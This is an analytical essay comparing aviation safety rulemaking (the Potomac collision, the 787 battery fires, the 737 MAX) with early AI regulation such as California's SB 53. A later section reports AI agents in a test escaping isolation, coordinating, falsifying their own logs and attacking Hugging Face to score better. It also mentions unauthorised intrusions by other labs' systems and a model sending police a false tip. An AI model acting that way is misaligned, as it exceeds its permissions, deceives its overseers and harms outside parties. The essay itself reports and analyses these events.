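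The Air Line Pilots Association still objected because the amended bill let some aircraft use portable receivers. The union wanted a full system built into commercial aircraft, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. The union has the better argument for airliners, whose crews have little time to study a tablet during an approach. For a small private plane, a cheap portable receiver is much better than nothing, and an expensive mandate might keep some owners from using busy airspace or from flying at all.

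The House passed ALERT by 396 votes to 10 in April. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the bill gave the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention equipment, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and special missions. The victims' families objected that some of the technology the bill relied on was not yet on the market. They feared that operators would ask for waivers and that Congress would come under pressure to delay. Their fear is reasonable, because Congress had already extended the deadline for TCAS.

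For months the House and Senate could not agree on a single text. In July, Homendy said that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). On 17 November, leaders of the two chambers' transport committees announced an agreement in principle that aircraft required to have ADS-B Out must also have ADS-B In (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). The agreement settled only the civilian provisions. Cantwell said there was no deal on the military ones, and there was no bill text yet (AviationPros, *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*).

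In early December 2026, nearly two years after the collision, there was still no law because lawmakers had not settled the military provisions. The obstacle is unusual among the cases here because the Pentagon would have to accept limits on its own flights, which a committee that oversees civil aviation cannot easily impose. The airlines' equipment is available, and the FAA no longer objects.

### What the FAA changed without a law

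The FAA first removed part of Route 4 from the charts. It later abolished Routes 4 and 6 and redrew several others to keep helicopters away from airliners. The NTSB judged that the first restrictions went further than it had asked.

Despite these measures, two airliners had to abort landings in May 2025 because a Black Hawk came too close, and the FAA suspended Army training flights in the area, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*. This time the agency acted on a near miss, although it is hard to know whether it would have done so before the January collision. The Army planned to resume the flights in December 2026 but postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected. An official said the Army now hoped to start in January 2027, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The FAA would have to approve the flights first.

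The FAA also cut the airport's limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026 after a safety assessment and the addition of tower staff. The agency has refused to adjust the limit, presumably the newer one, until it finishes a study in 2027. In May 2026 it said it had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes near congested airports. Controllers there must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. These details come from UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), which also summarises a November 2026 review by the National Academies. The review found that some of the weaknesses in the safety system persisted, and advised Congress to require a public assessment of safety and capacity before allowing more flights at the airport.

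Ending visual separation is probably the most important of these changes for the rest of the country, because safety will no longer depend on a pilot looking at the right aircraft at night. It will also slow some traffic, which the FAA had used visual separation to avoid.

### New uses of the data

In April 2025 the FAA published an analysis of charted helicopter routes at other US airports, using flight paths, TCAS events and near-miss reports. It found hazards and proposed changes. Reagan National was due a separate review, which the NTSB believed was still unfinished in January 2026. The FAA completed an audit of all its helicopter charts in November 2025 and set itself a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the necessary updates.

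The agency has also begun to use machine learning. For the NTSB's investigation, it had an AI model sort reports of close calls near Reagan National by subject. The model identified missed traffic warnings, poor coordination between controllers, and evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33. These were relevant, but one person could have read the 200 or so reports in a few days, and everyone already knew where the collision had happened. A better test would be to give the model only reports from before 2024, from every airport in the country, and see whether Reagan National stood out. Even if it did, the FAA would still have to be willing to move the route.

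There is some evidence that the FAA now acts on such warnings. Its head, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers in December 2025 that its safety team had identified controller workload as a growing risk and that the agency had temporarily reduced flights in response. But in February 2026 Homendy said that the FAA was only starting to evaluate its data and still lacked a simple definition of a close call. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB asked the FAA to write one and to publish a database of close encounters and their locations. A public database would let airlines, the Army and local controllers see the same figures, and would make it much harder for the FAA to leave a cluster of near misses unexamined.

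## Safety requirements written before any accident: the Boeing 787 battery

Near misses cannot reveal a hazard in an aircraft that has not yet entered service. The FAA writes some requirements for new designs in advance, as special conditions, and in 2007 it issued them for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The conditions addressed the right hazard, but Boeing's evidence that the batteries met them was wrong. In January 2013 two batteries failed within nine days, though nobody died.

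### The 2007 special conditions

The 787 has two large batteries of the same model. One starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, and the other powers essential equipment if the normal supply fails. Older airliners used nickel-cadmium or lead-acid batteries for these jobs. The FAA had tightened its rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after a rise in battery fires and failures on small aircraft.

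The FAA wrote safety requirements for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries before any accident. Boeing told the agency in September 2004 that it intended to use the batteries, and the FAA found that its existing rules didn't cover the ways they could fail. Phone makers and the electric vehicle industry had already reported safety problems with them. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787 came out four years before Boeing delivered the first aircraft. The FAA had already adopted similar conditions for the Airbus A380 in December 2006, and its *Special Conditions* (2007) for the Boeing 777-300ER followed in June 2007.

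The 787 had to meet nine conditions. The most important required the battery's design to rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". In this process, which engineers call thermal runaway, a damaged cell heats up, and the heat speeds up the chemical reactions that produce it. Other conditions prohibited hazardous build-ups of gas and required automatic control of charging and protection against the greatest heat that a short circuit could generate.

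The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire, and later stressed that preventing one was critical. The FAA replied that the conditions were already meant to prevent battery fires, and made no change.

### Boeing's estimate

Boeing then had to show that its design complied. It classified smoke with fire as a catastrophic failure, which had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. It classified smoke without fire as a hazardous failure, with a limit of once in 10 million flight hours.

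Boeing's analysis, as described in the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), found that overcharging was the only known way for a battery to catch fire. Boeing therefore added several protections against overcharging. It accepted that a cell could also short-circuit internally, but assumed that the worst result would be smoke from that cell. Each battery has eight cells, and Boeing did not expect the heat to spread from one to the next.

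Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent, meaning release gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. It based this rate on the record of similar industrial cells from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the 787's batteries. About 14,000 of those cells were in use, and none had failed.

Two incidents during development had given warning of the danger. In November 2006 a 787 battery caught fire at a supplier's building while being charged for a test, probably because one cell short-circuited internally and at least one other was then overcharged. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the aircraft's electrical system, again probably because of an internal short circuit. The FAA knew of both events. Boeing's suppliers redesigned the battery twice to deal with charging and discharging, but neither redesign addressed what would happen if a short circuit in one cell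 heated its neighbours.

### Boston and Takamatsu

On 7 January 2013 a Japan Airlines 787 landed in Boston after a twelve-hour flight from Tokyo. The 183 passengers and 11 crew had left when cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic found two small flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit's battery. Firefighters took about an hour and 40 minutes to bring the fire under control, and one suffered a minor burn. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown for 169 hours.

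Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 climbing through 32,000 feet over Japan. The pilots smelled something unusual and landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes after the first warning. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), four of the 137 people on board were slightly hurt on the evacuation slides.

The 50 aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours between them. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of failures in that time was 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 75,000. The actual rate was one failure per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the estimate.

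The first failure alone should have made the FAA doubt the estimate, because if the estimate were right, there was only about a 1 in 200 chance of a failure so early. Four days after the Boston fire, the agency announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the US fleet on 16 January, the day the second battery failed in the air with passengers on board, and other countries grounded theirs too. This was quick by the standards of the earlier cases, and the FAA acted before anyone had died.

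### What the tests had missed

In both aircraft the heat spread through the battery, which Boeing had assumed would not happen. Boeing based this assumption mainly on a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and the cells beside it got warmer but didn't vent.

The investigators repeated the test, varying the temperature and whether the battery case was electrically grounded, as it is on the aircraft.

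| Tester | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did the failure spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 50–59°F (10–15°C) | No | No |
| NTSB | 52–57°F (11–14°C) | Yes, in part | No |
| NTSB | 158°F (70°C) | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 86°F (30°C) | No | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 86°F (30°C) | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 158°F (70°C) | Yes | Yes |

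GS Yuasa had chosen the mildest combination in the table, a cool battery with no ground connection. The test temperature was typical of the equipment bay in flight, but the battery was approved for use at up to 158°F. Boeing had taken that limit from nickel-cadmium batteries, and the NTSB found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 144°F (62°C). GS Yuasa had also used an early version of the battery and left no record of repeating the test.

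The Japan Transport Safety Board considered the missing ground connection the most important factor. It thought that the first cell had probably swollen, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal bar. Current then flowed through the grounded case, and the arcs helped the heat spread. This fits the two tests at 86°F, but the failure also spread through an ungrounded battery at 158°F. With only one trial of each combination, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. A single test at one setting was certainly too little evidence for an assumption on which the whole battery's safety depended.

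The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing the battery to withstand the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this flaw. Neither organisation had required a certification test in which one cell of an installed battery went into thermal runaway. Some of the people who checked the analysis for the FAA were Boeing employees, because the law lets the agency delegate such work to manufacturers. The FAA had never audited GS Yuasa's factory because it regarded the battery as part of a redundant system and therefore not critical.

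The existing conditions already prohibited thermal runaway, so stronger wording would probably not have helped. The FAA needed to specify how a manufacturer had to prove compliance. Draft guidance that Boeing said it had used recommended extra caution when a critical assumption could not be fully justified.

In March 2014, a team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways of correcting problems. The way the FAA and Boeing handled the redesign gives the second claim some support. But the team was partly judging its colleagues' work, and the NTSB's detailed criticism eight months later is more convincing.

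### How the fix worked

Investigators never found out what had started the short circuits. They suspected cold weather, metal debris from manufacturing, wrinkles in the cells' windings, and overheating at a riveted joint. Boeing therefore had to assume that a cell would fail again, much as the FAA couldn't rely on removing every ignition source from fuel tanks.

The redesign reduced the electrical stress on the cells and added insulation between them, so a failure was less likely to start or spread. Boeing also put each battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. If the battery overheated, pressure would burst a thin metal disc and the gases would escape through the duct. The 2007 conditions had not required such an enclosure. In April 2013 the FAA required the changes and let the aircraft return to service, a little over three months after grounding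 it.

On 14 January 2014 a cell overheated in the redesigned main battery of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport. Preliminary findings indicated that only one cell had vented and that the enclosure had held the leaked fluid. The fleet had by then flown less than 250,000 hours, so its three battery failures amounted to about 120 times the estimated rate. Boeing had evidently not stopped cells from failing, but it had made a failure much less dangerous.

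Boeing accepted the NTSB's finding on the cause and said it remained confident in the redesign, according to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*. An FAA spokeswoman said the fires had helped the agency, which had already approved the aircraft, better understand the hazards of lithium-ion batteries.

### How many safe hours prove a battery safe?

Boeing could not have checked its estimate by flying the aircraft for a while first. Suppose that failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is:

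chance of no failures = e^(−rN)

If r is high, a long run without failures is unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

After N hours without a failure, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/N. It takes 30 million hours without a failure to show that a battery fails less than once in 10 million hours. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of 50 would need 200 years to fly that long, and a fleet of 1,000 would need ten. Showing that battery fires meet their limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion hours without a fire.

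Even if neither battery had failed in January 2013, 51,662 hours of operation would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below one in 17,000 hours. A bad estimate of the failure rate can therefore go undetected for years, though one or two early failures are enough to discredit it.

The record of the industrial cells looks better by this measure. A failure rate of one in 10 million hours for an eight-cell battery means one in 80 million for each cell, so a manufacturer would need 240 million cell-hours without a failure. If 14,000 cells were in use around the clock, they would reach that in about two years. There may therefore have been enough data, but they came from cells used for a different purpose. Industrial cells don't go through repeated changes of altitude, for example. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used, and more industrial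 data could not have made up for that.

Requirements written before an aircraft enters service must therefore be based on models and tests. A test can be much more informative than an hour of normal operation because engineers can cause a failure instead of waiting for one. After the 787 failures, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers force a cell into thermal runaway under worst-case conditions, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. Such tests can show whether the aircraft would survive a cell failure, but not how often cells will fail. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA consult independent experts early when approving new technology.

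### The 737 MAX: a forecast between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, had responded to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

After the crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Good Morning America reported the result as the potential for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a change. It relied on an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to respond if the trim system kept pushing the nose down, but did not mention MCAS by name.

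The estimate of 15 crashes assumed that there would be no repair. The FAA expected one, so the estimate does not show that the agency was willing to accept that many crashes. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix might take about six weeks, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The relevant risk was the risk to passengers until the fix was ready.

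Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash is about 4 per cent in six weeks and 11 per cent in the 132 days that passed before the next one. The forecast implied lower figures, since the fleet was still small and the directive was supposed to help. But even a chance of 1 or 2 per cent is high when the likely result is the death of everyone on board.

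On 10 March 2019, before the fix was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Two crashes in the first 22 months of service suggest that the estimated probability was too low, although a single crash could not have proved it wrong.

The FAA's decision depended on pilots being able to deal with the fault. Ali Bahrami, who had signed the 787 battery conditions in 2007 and was now the agency's top safety official, told committee staff that he had seen no serious warning signs in the facts about MCAS, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal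 documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

As with the battery, the critical assumption about the MAX was about what would happen after the first failure, and evidence against it was available before the deaths. But the FAA grounded the 787 after two failures that killed nobody, and kept the MAX in service after a crash that killed 189 people. One likely reason is that nobody could expect a crew to stop a battery from burning, whereas the FAA could believe that better-informed pilots would cope with MCAS.

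### Air taxis and the 2024 powered-lift rule

In October 2024 the FAA issued a rule on pilot training and operations for powered-lift aircraft, which take off and land vertically like helicopters but fly on wings in between. Companies were developing several of them as electric air taxis, but none had started commercial service in the United States, so the rule was not a response to air taxi crashes. It lasts ten years so that the FAA can use early experience when it writes a permanent rule.

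A few years without a death would be little evidence that the rule had worked. If 100 air taxis each flew 1,000 hours a year, a first year without a fatal accident would show only that the fatal accident rate was probably below one per 33,000 hours. A rule so strict that hardly anyone could fly would also result in no deaths, so success also requires that the aircraft enter service.

A better sign would be that the aircraft and its pilot cope when something fails, as happened with the redesigned 787 battery at Narita. The FAA could also ask manufacturers to publish their predicted failure rates before service begins and then compare them with the actual rates. If a company correctly predicted one serious battery failure in 10 million hours, the chance of seeing one in the first 100,000 hours would be only about 1 per cent. A failure that early would give the FAA good reason to restrict flights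 until someone had found the mistaken assumption, even if the aircraft had landed safely.

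## Regulating AI before a catastrophe

When the FAA wrote its conditions for the 787's batteries, lithium-ion cells had already failed in phones, and engineers could make a cell fail on purpose to see what happened. Governments that want to prevent an AI catastrophe have less evidence to work from, because no such catastrophe has happened yet and experts have no agreed test for whether a system could cause one.

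*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in regulating general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code. These systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

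### How large could a first catastrophe be?

The main reason to regulate AI before a catastrophe is that copies of one model can run in thousands of places at once, so a single flaw could do far more damage than a plane crash before anyone corrected it. Aviation regulators can learn from crashes because each crash does limited damage. After a DC-10 crash killed 346 people in 1974, the authorities could still order repairs to every other DC-10.

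California's main AI safety law, SB 53, sets a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers three ways this could happen: AI helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, AI commits a serious crime on its own, or people lose control of a system. Many airliner crashes have killed more than 50 people, but supporters of early rules worry most about events hundreds or thousands of times larger.

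Their critics reply that predictions of these events are guesses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the best-known version, from *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from AI with human-level abilities, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and they don't want policymakers to act on speculative estimates.

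They are right that nobody can give a reliable probability of a catastrophe. But that also means nobody knows the probability is negligible, and a government that does nothing is in effect betting that it is.

### What the accident record leaves out

Relying on a cost-benefit analysis based on past accidents means making that bet, because the analysis includes no benefit from preventing something that has never happened. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, as it was for cargo pilots' hours. By the 3/N bound used for the 787 battery, the four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 show only that AI catastrophes probably happen less than 0.75 times a year. Even that assumes that newer systems are no more dangerous than older ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed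 during launch in 1986.

Regulators can use a break-even calculation instead. Suppose a set of AI rules costs $500 million a year and each death prevented is valued at $14.2 million, the Department of Transportation's current figure. The table shows how often the rules would have to prevent an event to pay for themselves.

| Deaths in one event | Value of preventing it | The rules break even if they prevent one every |
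|---|---|---|
| 67, as in the Potomac collision | $951 million | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | $142 billion | 284 years |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 28,400 years |

For the largest event, the rules would be worth their cost even if they reduced its yearly chance by only 1 in 28,400. This supports early rules, but no one can measure a change that small, so the same arithmetic would support almost any rule, good or bad, if someone could imagine a large enough disaster.

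The calculation also assumes that the rules reduce the danger. They might increase it by pushing development to less careful companies or countries, much as requiring child seats on planes would lead some families to drive instead. Large stakes are a good reason to look for effective rules, but they aren't evidence that a particular rule works.

### Slow laws and fast systems

Supporters of early action also point to the pace of development. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one) could reliably complete grew from those that take a human programmer under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. If task length kept tripling every year, it would grow about 35-fold in 39 months, the time the FAA needs to make a rule when there are no delays. A legislature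 that started work after the first disaster would be writing rules for systems that companies had already replaced.

This argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because rules written today may also be out of date by the time they apply. Several laws and bills, for instance, cover only models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues found that much of the improvement in models now comes from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work out each answer. A threshold based only on initial training may therefore miss some dangerous models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose ideas shaped SB 53, criticized such thresholds more strongly in its final version than in its draft.

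*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was opposing a proposed three-year ban on states making AI rules, but his point applies equally to a detailed technical rule that nobody can change for three years. One remedy is to give a rule an expiry date, as the FAA did with its ten-year rule for air taxis. SB 53 takes the milder approach of directing state agencies to keep its requirements current, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

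### Costs and incumbents

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over far more customers, and may even gain if the rules drive out smaller rivals.

The objection is weaker for laws that apply only to the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If an operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Few new companies would meet those conditions, but they might still hesitate to grow past the limits, and the bill would not cover a dangerous model developed cheaply.

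The industry's cost estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what a safety law for a few large developers would cost. Schruers's association calculated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, assuming faster AI adoption.

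### What counts as enough evidence?

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. But Casper and colleagues think a high standard of proof can stop governments from collecting evidence.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the existing evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many have taken money from the companies that new rules would affect. They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

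Some writers compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation in the 1960s. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse such calls, but not that Bommasani and his co-authors were doing so or were wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a use of AI is substantive, while requirements to assess risks, keep records and report incidents are process rules. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process requirement. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

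Aviation has both substantive rules and process rules. The fuel tank inerting requirement was substantive, while the requirement for 25-hour voice recorders was closer to a process rule, because a recorder doesn't prevent the accident it records. The FAA could not show that the recorders would save enough lives to cover their cost. The same difficulty applies to AI, and Casper and colleagues give it too little attention when they call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks to society. They should compare the cost with how much the paperwork reduces those risks, which depends on whether anyone uses it.

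The two camps agree more than their dispute suggests. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. That comes close to supporting process rules before anyone has proved a catastrophic risk. They could still disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much proof a ban or a licensing system needs.

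### Laws adopted before any catastrophe

Several governments have already passed process rules of this kind. Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would produce evidence about AI risks and checked seven countries and blocs against the list in February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five, mainly through its AI Act. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety, and had only proposed two others.

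In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to check whether their models could cause mass deaths, hire outside auditors every year and keep a means of shutting the models down. Eight members of Congress from California called the dangers hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies to disclose more but doesn't require audits or a means of shutting models down.

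*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table's start date for New York's law comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Law | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
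|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Risk assessments, safety plans, monitoring after release, incident reports | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, risk assessments of internal use, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework, disclosure, incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
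| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework, disclosure, incident reports | Enacted |

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state an assessment every three months of the risks from using their own models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

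The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law for building on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks and leaving companies room to experiment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

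Whatever their weaknesses, these laws are evidence against the theory that governments make safety rules only after people have died. Legislators adopted them mostly because of forecasts and tests. But the veto of SB 1047 shows that the lack of a disaster can weaken a law before it passes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. According to Mission Local, they accessed the internet without permission, left messages for one another on a message board and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to do better in the test.

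The direct victim was a company, and the accounts mention no deaths or injuries. Over the following months, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also entered other organisations' computers without authorisation, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

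The Hugging Face attack fits the definition of a precursor event fairly well. It did no serious physical harm, but it showed that agents could escape from a test, work together and attack an outsider without anyone ordering them to. If similar agents entered a hospital's network or an electricity grid, people could die.

It is much harder to say how close the attack came to a disaster. Near Reagan National Airport, analysts could estimate the risk of a collision from radar measurements of the distance between aircraft, but AI has no measurement equivalent to a 75-foot gap. The agents' success against one company doesn't show how they would do against a better-protected target, or whether they would ever cause deaths.

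*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. It applied them to ten cases, then changed details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changed. One case was a near miss in which nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. In another, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded that case because AI could have helped to detect the danger but had not caused it. An aviation investigator would probably disagree with this reasoning, since the NTSB counted the lack of smoke detectors among the causes of the ValuJet crash, although it had not started the fire.

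### A reporting law that did not apply

SB 53 was seven months old when OpenAI disclosed the attack. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, although it seemed to be the kind of evidence the law was meant to collect. The law requires reports only of a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated when they escaped.

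This strongly supports the warning that early rules may contain wrong assumptions. Lawmakers had reason to exclude evaluations, since companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in them and would otherwise have to report every successful test. But they seem not to have allowed for the possibility that a test could harm someone outside it. Boeing had made a similar mistake with the 787 when it assumed that a failure in one battery cell would not spread to others.

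That doesn't mean California should have waited. The law set a threshold that people could then judge too high, and amending a law is usually quicker than writing one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, later asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and was running for Congress at the time. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, claimed only that California could have started setting up mandatory audits. That seems right, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test in time. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had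 no regrets. Khanna still preferred a federal law.

### The response up to December 2026

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the release of a new model after internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development that month, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

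The government's responses differed widely in legal force:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | None unless a bill passes |
| 29 September | AI companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |
| October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding demand for documents, under existing law |
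| October | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI | Depends on the courts, under existing consumer law |
| 10 November | Members of the House introduce the American AI Security Act | None unless it passes |
| 18 November | California publishes recommendations for new AI safety laws | None by themselves |

The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press (2026), but no one can enforce it in court. The FTC's inquiry became public the next day, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The agency protects consumers and can demand documents about safety incidents, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack didn't prompt it, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears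 put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

Some of the bills were also older than the attack. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from 4 June. It would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. In 2025, two senators had proposed mandatory government testing of the most powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This fits Kingdon's theory, as did the money for radar and radio beacons after the Grand Canyon collision.

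In early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, so the warnings had not yet changed binding federal rules. Fewer than five months had passed since the attack, which is too short a time to conclude that only deaths would change them. Congress took more than two years to create the FAA after the Grand Canyon collision. Nearly two years after 67 people died over the Potomac, it had still not passed the law on collision-warning equipment.

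The politics of AI regulation may also change. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll combined AI safety with the effect of data centres on local communities, which is a different complaint. The law firm expects the new majorities to push for safety rules, but any bill will need the signature of a president who has resisted such rules.

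State laws could even become weaker. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies that month to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and that governors and members of both parties questioned whether he had the power to do so. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed.

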